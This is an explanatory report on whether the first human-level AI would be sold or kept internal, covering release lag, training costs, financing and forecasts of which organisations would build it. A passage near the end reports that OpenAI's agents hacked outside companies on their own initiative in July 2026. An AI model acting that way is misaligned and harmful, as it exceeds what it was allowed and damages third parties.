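# Would the first human-level AI be sold or kept inside, and which organisations would hold it first?

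## What is the difference between developing human-level AI and releasing it?

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can. It is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though some definitions of AGI set a higher bar than others. Developing such a system means getting it to work on one's own computers, while releasing it means letting other people use it, which in the ordinary commercial sense means selling it to anyone who will pay. A developer could release the system months or years after developing it, or decide never to release it.

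A common forecast is that the first human-level AI would initially be used inside the large company or well-funded research group that built it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies developing them. That much is hard to deny, because a model has to exist before anyone can sell it, and its makers will want to try it out. They also made a stronger claim, that companies will probably use a growing number of their best systems only internally, "possibly for the entirety of their service period". This is more doubtful, since a company that never sells its best product gives up the revenue from it.

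A developer can easily keep a model unreleased after training it. A training run is a very large computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can then run the model, which is called inference. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell customers the output, so they decide who gets access, when, and to how much of what the model can do. Organisations that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached are called frontier developers.

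### The disputed threshold

Calling a human-level system the "first" assumes that people would recognise one, and the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 gave some reason to doubt that they would. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Asked whether Astra could mark its arrival, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. On whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had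 in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted this exchange from The New Stack.

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, was more cautious. It defines AGI as the capacity to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to explore and work out the goal before they can reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best score on each of two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long histories.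 With the OpenAI features, Astra also took fewer actions than the median among people who finished the level on 96% of levels.

Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% on the harness with OpenAI's features, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard one. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test on the standard harness, where Astra fell well short. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that mastering the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. The foundation called Astra a step-function change in capability but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

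Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". She said the charter's wording makes the threshold depend on what labour markets happen to reward, while "smarter" leaves open which humans, at what, and with which tools.

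Some of this disagreement is about definitions. A system that outperformed people in four-fifths of all valuable work would meet the charter's "most" but fail a definition that said "all" or "nearly all". The rest is about what Astra can do, and the evidence on that was mixed. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found at launch that Astra did better than the model it replaced on long knowledge-work tasks, but worse by about as much on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. The second result is some evidence against a claim about economically valuable work. No public evidence establishes that Astra can do nearly all the cognitive work of a skilled person, and Brockman offered his view partly as a guess about how people will look back.

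If he is right, OpenAI has already partly answered the question by selling Astra to ordinary subscribers soon after announcing it. If the critics are right, the first human-level system is still to come, and Astra's release is only a hint of how a company might treat it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to subscribers and programmers on 17 November, according to the Romanian outlet Realitatea in *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

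The vagueness also matters when a company keeps a system inside. Walsh can look for things an eight-year-old does better only if he has access to the model. During internal use, the people best placed to judge whether the system has passed the threshold are the company's own employees, and the company has its own reasons to speak or keep quiet. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also says that it is "sort of" here. A developer that wanted to keep a system secret would instead have an incentive to deny that it had reached AGI, and a loose definition would let it do so sincerely.

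### From training to open weights

Between a finished training run and unrestricted public use there are several stages, each of which widens the circle of users:

- End of training: the weights exist, and the developer's researchers can test the model.
- Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use the model, and nobody outside the organisation can.
- Limited external access: selected partners or vetted users get the model, before a general release or instead of one.
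- General availability: any ordinary customer can buy or use the model, while the weights stay with the developer.
- Open weights: anyone may download the weights and run the model. A developer can take a product off sale, but it cannot recall copies that other people already hold.

Few models go through all of these stages, or in this order. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that internal deployment can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months before releasing it to the public. Internal use can also begin before training ends. The paper cites Anthropic's account that its staff were already using snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in the model's training. Publishing a model's weights is usually a separate decision about a different model. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it began selling GPT-5,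 a considerably stronger model whose weights it kept private.

Definitions also differ on where internal deployment ends and limited external access begins. Meta counts a model as internal when only its own personnel can use it. Pistillo sets this beside a definition from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which also allows use by a few outside experts. Meta's stricter definition is more useful here because giving even a few outsiders access can change who benefits from a model and who knows what it can do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a clear case of limited external access. The project's partners used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public release, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

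A single model can also be at several stages at once. Astra became generally available for tasks such as writing and spreadsheets within days or weeks of its launch, but OpenAI reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Approved customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use the model for common cyber-defence work but not to develop exploits, and the version for ordinary subscribers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, as Forlini reported.

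A system is generally available once people can buy it, even if few of them use it. In 2024 Anthropic offered a test version of "computer use", in which a model operates a computer through its screen as a person would. Nearly two years later, Forlini noted, most people still did not work that way. A human-level system could likewise be on sale for years before most firms had reorganised their work around it, and this slow adoption would not show that the developer had held anything back. Conversely, a system that nobody can buy may already be doing a large share of the work at the company that made it.

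### Release lag and the internal–public gap

How far the public is behind AI developers can be measured in months or in capability. Release lag is the time from a model's first internal use to its general availability. The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between the best model inside a developer and the best one the public can use, whoever made it. The two rise and fall together while progress is steady, but when progress speeds up, the gap can grow even if the lag doesn't.

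The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it possible to put numbers on this. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Call it 15 to keep the arithmetic simple. If a developer's internal models improve at the same steady rate and each waits the same time for release, then

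gap = rate of internal progress × release lag.

At 15 points a year, a four-month lag produces a gap of 5 points. If progress inside the developer triples to 45 points a year, perhaps because its models have begun to do much of the research, the same lag produces a gap of 15 points. For comparison, Epoch's trend line is at about 165 on the day of Astra's launch, so 15 points is nearly the whole distance from GPT-5 to the frontier thirteen months later.

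| Internal progress (ECI points a year) | Release lag | Internal–public gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 months | 5 points |
| 45 | 4 months | 15 points |
| 45 | about 40 days | 5 points |

To keep the public as close behind as before, a developer would have to release its models three times as fast, with the lag shown in the bottom row.

The gap grows from 5 points to 15 over four months. Two months after the speed-up, the internal model is 7.5 points above where it stood when the speed-up began. The public is using a model from two months before the speed-up, which is 2.5 points below that mark, so the gap is 10 points. Throughout the four months, the public sees only models that predate the speed-up, arriving at the old pace, so an outsider watching the release lag and the public trend line would see no change while the gap tripled.

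This is a simplified model. A rival's release can narrow the gap without changing anyone's lag, because the public can buy from whoever sells the best model. Safeguards can also keep a gap open in one field, as with Astra and hacking, that a general index would barely reflect. The scores are rough too. Epoch puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a 90% interval from about 159 to 165, so a gap of 5 points is no wider than the uncertainty about a single model. A gap of 15 points would be easy to detect if someone outside the developer could test the internal model.

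### What the forecasts date

The same distinction affects how to read the best-known forecasts of AGI. In its two main questions on AGI, the forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" system and the first fully general system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In late October 2026, the median answer was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the fully general one, from about 1,900.

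The two thresholds are far apart. An older text of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things: pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person by conversation; score 90% on a test of common-sense reading; match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam; and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. These tasks demand much less than the work of a skilled person. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stricter question on the prediction market Manifold, includes a two-hour Turing test with images and audio.

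For a system kept inside, the rule for setting the date matters more than the required feats. Under the older text, the date is the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other report describes the system and its capabilities to the general public. If a company has a qualifying system at work in January 2029 but first describes it publicly in October, the question resolves to October, and the result does not show the nine-month delay. If the company never describes the system and a rival announces one in 2031, the question resolves to 2031 and the rival is counted as first. A Metaculus date is therefore best read as the latest point by which development will have happened. It is not necessarily a release date, since a paper about a system that nobody outside can use would settle the question.

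## What does it cost to train such a system, and who can pay?

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, so the cost is unknown. Researchers can only estimate the cost of the largest training runs so far. If the first human-level system is built with today's methods, training it will probably cost at least as much as those runs did, and possibly far more.

### The parts of the bill

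Chips are usually the largest cost. Developers train models on specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs, which they mount in servers and link by fast networks so that tens of thousands can work on one model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the whole cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff share includes the stock that companies give their researchers, and falls to 19–33% without it.

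Electricity costs much less than the machines that use it. Epoch AI modelled a data centre whose computers can draw one gigawatt, with electricity at about 8.3 cents a kilowatt-hour. Power accounts for about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost. Sites with a large grid connection and the right permits are scarcer than electricity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack worked with several site developers at once to avoid waiting for one company to build everything.

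Developers also pay for data. They license text, hire people to write and grade answers, and use existing models to generate training material, which adds to the computing bill. Some of the cost can come later, as when Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Before the final training run, which produces the named model, researchers train many smaller models to find out which ideas work. Some of the models they train are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took less than half of the research computing budget at all three companies they could estimate.

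### How fast the cost has risen

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of each training run as the value its chips lost during the run plus the electricity, because the company still owns the chips afterwards. By this measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train and Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Training costs for models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive of their time had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, training the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Estimates for the same runs at cloud rental prices were about twice as high and grew at nearly the same rate.

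Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives a faster rise in training cost, 3.5 times a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Dividing 5 by 1.5 gives about 3.3, so cheaper chips explain most of why cost has grown more slowly than compute.

The cost of the most expensive single run seems to have risen more slowly than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts it from Epoch AI's database and finds a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year. One reason is that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought the growth would probably resume, because companies had kept building data centres. The database may also be missing some larger runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't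 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025.

### A run the size of Grok 4

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second at its peak. In practice it achieves much less, because it spends time waiting for data to arrive from memory and from other chips. If it runs at 35% of its peak, then

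chip-hours = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million.

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending uses $2 an hour as the general market rate for an H100. At that rate, the run costs about $0.8 billion. This fits Poleg's chart reasonably well, because ten times GPT-4's cost is $400 million by the method of Cottier and colleagues, and estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high.

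The estimated cost depends heavily on how efficiently the chips run and how much they cost to rent. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15–35% of their peak in the main part of training, and lower still in the later stage where a model learns by trial and error. At 15%, the same run would take more than 900 million chip-hours and cost nearly $1.9 billion. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. That increase alone would raise the original estimate from $0.8 billion to $1 billion.

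With 100,000 chips, 400 million chip-hours take about five and a half months. A developer with fewer chips could train for longer, but Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake it. Finishing in nine months requires about 60,000 chips at once, so a much smaller cluster would take too long.

### The cluster and the research behind the run

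A developer can rent 400 million chip-hours only if someone else has already bought the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the cost they attributed to the training run itself. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre now costs $38 billion up front. The largest known site, which is close to a gigawatt, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If it cost about $38 billion, capacity equal to 100,000 H100s would cost around $2.5 billion, three times the rent for the run.

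The owner can use the chips afterwards for other models or for customers, so the full purchase should not be counted as the cost of one model. But someone has to commit the money before anyone knows whether the model will be any good. A developer that rents chips faces much the same problem, because cloud companies want long contracts for large amounts of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up Anthropic's named deals to roughly $800 billion over about ten years, and Anthropic cannot easily cancel most of them.

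Research adds to the cost of the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. They also estimated this share for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances to sell shares in Hong Kong.

| Developer | R&D computing over about a year | Share for final runs | R&D computing per $1 of final runs |
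|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $10 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $8 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $4 |

If these ratios held for the $0.8 billion run, research computing would cost between $3.5 billion and $8 billion, including the final run. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a smaller multiple, 1.2 to 4, based on evidence from GPT-3-era models. The newer ratios are also rough. The OpenAI figures come from documents prepared for investors, which included projections for the last part of the year. OpenAI's budget also covered several models and research that led to no product. The ratios compare dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer than final runs do, so the imbalance in computation is probably smaller.

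More recent accounts from Anthropic also show that it spends far more on computing for research than for serving customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. Epoch AI finds that computing cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

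Staff are a smaller expense than computing, though not a trivial one. According to Epoch AI, pay made up 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year. Anthropic projected that staff and all other non-computing costs would total $2.9 billion of its $9.7 billion in costs for 2025.

### Who can pay

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If it could run a single training job on all its chips at 35% of peak performance, it would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in 11 days. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to be more than twice as large by January 2028.

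The money behind such sites comes mostly from a few technology companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' own forecasts, as of the end of October, of their capital spending for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion of this in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

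Only part of the four companies' spending pays for frontier models. Google has said that about half its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs many chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together had less than half the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Even so, one year of the four companies' spending is about 900 times the cost of the example run. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, about $50 billion, is more than 60 times that cost.

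This pace is straining even the richest companies. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

A developer without that kind of cash can still build if it can persuade lenders. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. For the chips, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the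 protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Investors in the unprotected part are also repaid last, so the difference in interest overstates the value of Broadcom's promise. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on frontier developers. Anthropic can also raise money through its stock-market flotation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 800 million new shares at $70 to $78 each.

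Smaller developers have much less to spend. Z.ai's annual spending on research computing would pay for about a quarter of the example run, and MiniMax's for less than a fifth.

### Universities, non-profits and governments

Most universities have far too few chips to train such a system. Princeton's centre for language-model research had 300 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, which was a lot for a university. National machines are larger. Isambard-AI, the British government's AI supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000.

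| Computer | H100s or rough equivalent | Time for 400 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton's cluster | 300 | about 150 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | about 8 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | nearly 2 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 | 11 days |

These times are optimistic for the public machines, because hundreds of research groups share Isambard-AI and JUPITER, for climate models and drug discovery as well as AI, and no single project could use all of either machine for years at a time. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* summarises a study by Epoch AI of 500 AI supercomputers, in which private owners held most of the machines and governments a minority.

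Non-profits face the same costs. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build fully open models. This was one of the larger awards of its kind, but it would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the example run. OpenAI began as a non-profit and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise capital.

Governments, by contrast, could find the money if they wanted to. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under six months. The whole fund is a small fraction of what Microsoft alone expects to spend in 2026. Public programmes have mostly divided their machines among many researchers, and a state that wanted to train a frontier model would also have to hire people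 whom companies pay in stock.

### How much would a developer be willing to spend?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it might take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her central assumption was that a developer would spend up to $1 billion on a single training run in 2025, and that this figure would then double every two years until it reached 1% of US gross domestic product.

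The starting point has held up well. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would have cost about $0.8 billion at rental prices, or somewhat more if the chips ran less efficiently than in the example.

Her growth rate, a doubling every two years or a factor of about 1.4 a year, now looks too low. Poleg's chart implies a factor of about 2 a year for the most expensive training run, and Epoch AI's trend is 3.5. Developers' total budgets are also growing faster than her rate, with OpenAI's spending on computing roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's roughly quadrupling.

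No single run has come near the ceiling. Epoch AI expects all AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP, so 1% of GDP is roughly $330 billion, about 400 times the cost of the example run. At Cotra's pace, a developer would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s. With 3.5-fold growth a year, it would do so around 2030, but that pace is hard to sustain. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing each year would require total capital spending to more than double annually. It thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, companies could still make progress by training with the chips they had, but the largest runs could no longer grow as fast as they have.

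### Falling costs for latecomers

All these prices are for being early. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, through better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run that costs *C* today will cost *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. For the $0.8 billion run the choice of *g* makes an enormous difference:

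| Yearly improvement | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $270 million | $90 million |
| 10 times | $80 million | $8 million |
| 60 times | $13 million | $0.2 million |

Published estimates cover this whole range. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Aaron Scher argued in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that the improvement could be as high as 60-fold a year for developers catching up with a level of ability others had already reached. Cotra had assumed a much slower improvement, with a halving every two to three years.

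The high and low estimates partly measure different things. A developer that is catching up benefits from better algorithms, but it also knows which approach worked and can train on the stronger model's output, which is called distillation. It can therefore skip much of the exploration that takes up most of a leader's budget. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the three companies they studied. MiniMax puts a larger share of its research computing into final training runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a follower, and Anthropic has accused it of using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai is also a follower and its share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

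Even at the lowest of these rates, a grant like the Allen Institute's would be enough to pay for the final run in about a year and a half. So the cost of training can determine who is first without keeping others out for long. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI concluded that anything frontier models can do is likely to be widely available in less than a year.

This is a strong objection to the idea that the first developer would have the technology to itself, though the record may overstate how fast rivals could catch up with a system they could not use. So far, followers have been able to buy access to leading models, study them and distil from them. If a developer kept a human-level system inside, rivals would have no outputs to train on, and they might not know for some time that it existed or what kind of method produced it. Leaders also benefit from the same efficiency gains.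 A company with a million chips that learns to train ten times more cheaply can use the saving to build a stronger model.

It is also unclear whether poorer laboratories find more of the improvements. Epoch AI gives arguments on both sides. A shortage of chips pushes a laboratory such as China's DeepSeek to take risks on ideas that save computation, while a company about to start a very large training run has reason to use methods it knows. But researchers often need a lot of computing to check that an idea still works at large scale, and richer companies have more of it.

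### If a cheap method worked

Someone might also find a new method that reaches human level for a few million dollars. Cost would then give little reason to expect a large company or well-funded group to be first, because thousands of organisations could afford the training. A university group that published its method in the usual way would have almost no period of purely internal use.

The history of the field gives some reason to expect a cheap demonstration but not a cheap finished product. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained their best version, a translation program, on eight chips in three and a half days. Turning the design into something like GPT-4 took years and far larger training runs. Large companies employ many of the people who might find the next such method, and they run many of the experiments that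 would reveal it.

A small group that did reach human level would have the weights but few chips to run them on. To run thousands of copies, it would need someone else's computing power, so it would have to sell access, take investment or let a larger company buy it. If the method became known, companies with the largest clusters could repeat the training within days and then try it with a hundred times as much computation. The inventor might be first by only a few weeks, and the first organisation to use human-level AI on a large scale would probably be one that already had the chips.

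## Which organisations would hold it first, and for how long?

Forecasters mostly expect a company to build the first AGI. In late October 2026, 129 people on Metaculus gave an 87% chance that the group behind it will be part of a for-profit corporation, and 97 people gave an 11% chance that the group will be part of a government project. In July 2025 the figures were 90% and 11%, with 8% for a non-profit.

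The July figures add up to 109% because Metaculus asks about each type separately, and different people answer each question. The types also overlap. A company working under a defence contract might also count as a government project, and OpenAI is a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit foundation. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) lists the types together, though for transformative AI rather than AGI. In July 2025 its forecasters gave 76% to a for-profit group, 15% to a government, 5% each to a non-profit and an open-source community, and 4% to a university.

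### American companies

Three American companies have most of the probability on Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened in August 2025.

| | October 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 32.7% | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| Anthropic | 18.0% | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| OpenAI | 23.2% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Forecasters | 58 | 61 | 78 |

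Alphabet designs its own chips and can pay for them out of advertising revenue, so it depends less on lenders and Nvidia than Anthropic and OpenAI do. But its AI teams have to share those chips with its search, video and cloud businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on outside money but can put nearly all their computing into AI models.

The order of the three means little. Between October and June, 20 people joined the question and Anthropic rose by 8 points. If the forecast were a simple average, 20 newcomers who put Anthropic at about 50% would account for the whole rise, even if nobody else changed their mind. The June figures also predate the launch of Astra. In November 2025, traders on the play-money market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* put OpenAI and Microsoft at 29%, Google at 24% and Anthropic at 12%. That market rewards the first public announcement, so a company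 that announces its work readily has an edge over one that builds the system earlier and says nothing. Even so, The Information found Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, ahead on two markets on the same site.

People who answer the Metaculus question also get almost no feedback. It closes at the end of 2075, so some of them will never learn whether they were right. Their views on the date of AGI also change quickly. In June 2026 the median Metaculus date for the first general system was February 2033, and by late October it was November 2030. A comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that the crowd does worse than professional forecasters even on questions that resolve soon. The three companies' combined share is a little more informative than their order. It was 74% in October 2025 and 81% in June 2026.

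### Chinese companies

That left 19% in June for everybody else, including Meta, xAI, every Chinese developer and any company that does not exist yet.

Chips are the main obstacle for Chinese developers. American export controls deny them the most advanced ones, and those that have published accounts, Z.ai and MiniMax, spend a small fraction of what OpenAI spends. But they have stayed close behind the leaders at low cost, and their government could pool the country's chips in one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, raises the possibility that China would centralise AI development faster and more efficiently than the United States, and that a single American project would prompt it to try.

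If a Chinese company came first, it might not keep the system to itself for long. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, partly to win users abroad. But this is a commercial practice, and a company or government that believed it had human-level AI could end it immediately.

### Universities, non-profits and open-source developers

The cost of computing rules out most universities and non-profits unless somebody finds a much cheaper method. In October 2024, the 92 forecasters who had answered MaxR's Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, gave universities a 4% chance of being first. The play-money traders gave 0.7% to universities, non-profits and independent researchers together. Universities do have the advantage of being free to pursue odd ideas without a product in mind, and the few percent is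 roughly the forecasters' estimate of the chance that one of those ideas works.

An open-source community could try to pool its members' computers, but training needs constant communication between chips, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. The strongest open-weight models therefore come from companies, which train them in private and publish the weights afterwards. Even if its developer meant to give it away, a human-level system would probably begin inside one organisation, if only for the weeks it takes to test it.

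### A state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a government project in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks the alternatives are worse.

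The forecast depends on how governments behave in emergencies. In February 2020 few American politicians took Covid seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The Manhattan Project also began slowly, with Einstein writing to the president about an atomic bomb in 1939 and the full effort starting only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration, such as a model that hacks critical systems by itself, to change minds about AI in the same way.

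He argues that officials would then be unwilling to leave the system with a company, because no private firm could protect the weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. A chief executive would also personally control something with the military value of a nuclear arsenal. And if safety tests gave ambiguous results, a company racing its rivals could hardly stop for three months to find out why.

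Aschenbrenner doesn't think this requires nationalisation. The Pentagon buys aircraft from Boeing without owning the company. He imagines AI developers, cloud companies and the government forming a joint venture, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The same people might build the system on the same companies' chips, but the government would control its use. He expects companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence later, once the most dangerous period is over, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. If he is right, the public could wait a long time for the system even if its developer wanted to sell it.

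*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply from the following month, accepts his main premises but rejects the conclusion. It compares AI to electricity, steel and computing, which armies depend on and private firms supply. Governments keep only the last steps of weapons production secret. A model becomes a weapon only after somebody adds secret data, tools and instructions, and a government can guard those without owning the model. As evidence, the essay cites GPT-4, which solved about 2% of a set of real programming problems by itself and 14–23% with additional software.

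This argument was more persuasive in 2024. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies on their own initiative in July 2026. Armies would be interested in a model that can do that, even with little extra software.

The hacking was also close to the shock Aschenbrenner had predicted, so the government's response is an early test of his forecast. President Trump brought the leading developers to the White House, where they agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's head of research, according to the announcement reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). Scott Kupor, its vice-chair, said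 it was considering how to check companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. These are steps towards supervising companies, and there is no sign that the force will build its own system. Developers have also committed $2.4 billion of computing to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, but that is less than a twentieth of what OpenAI alone expects to spend on computing in 2026.

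A government can be heavily involved without merging the developers. Forethought suggests it could work with several at once through defence contracts and public–private partnerships. Forethought also doubts that rising costs will leave only one developer. If a human-level system brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. Forethought still considers a single project plausible, but tentatively thinks it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

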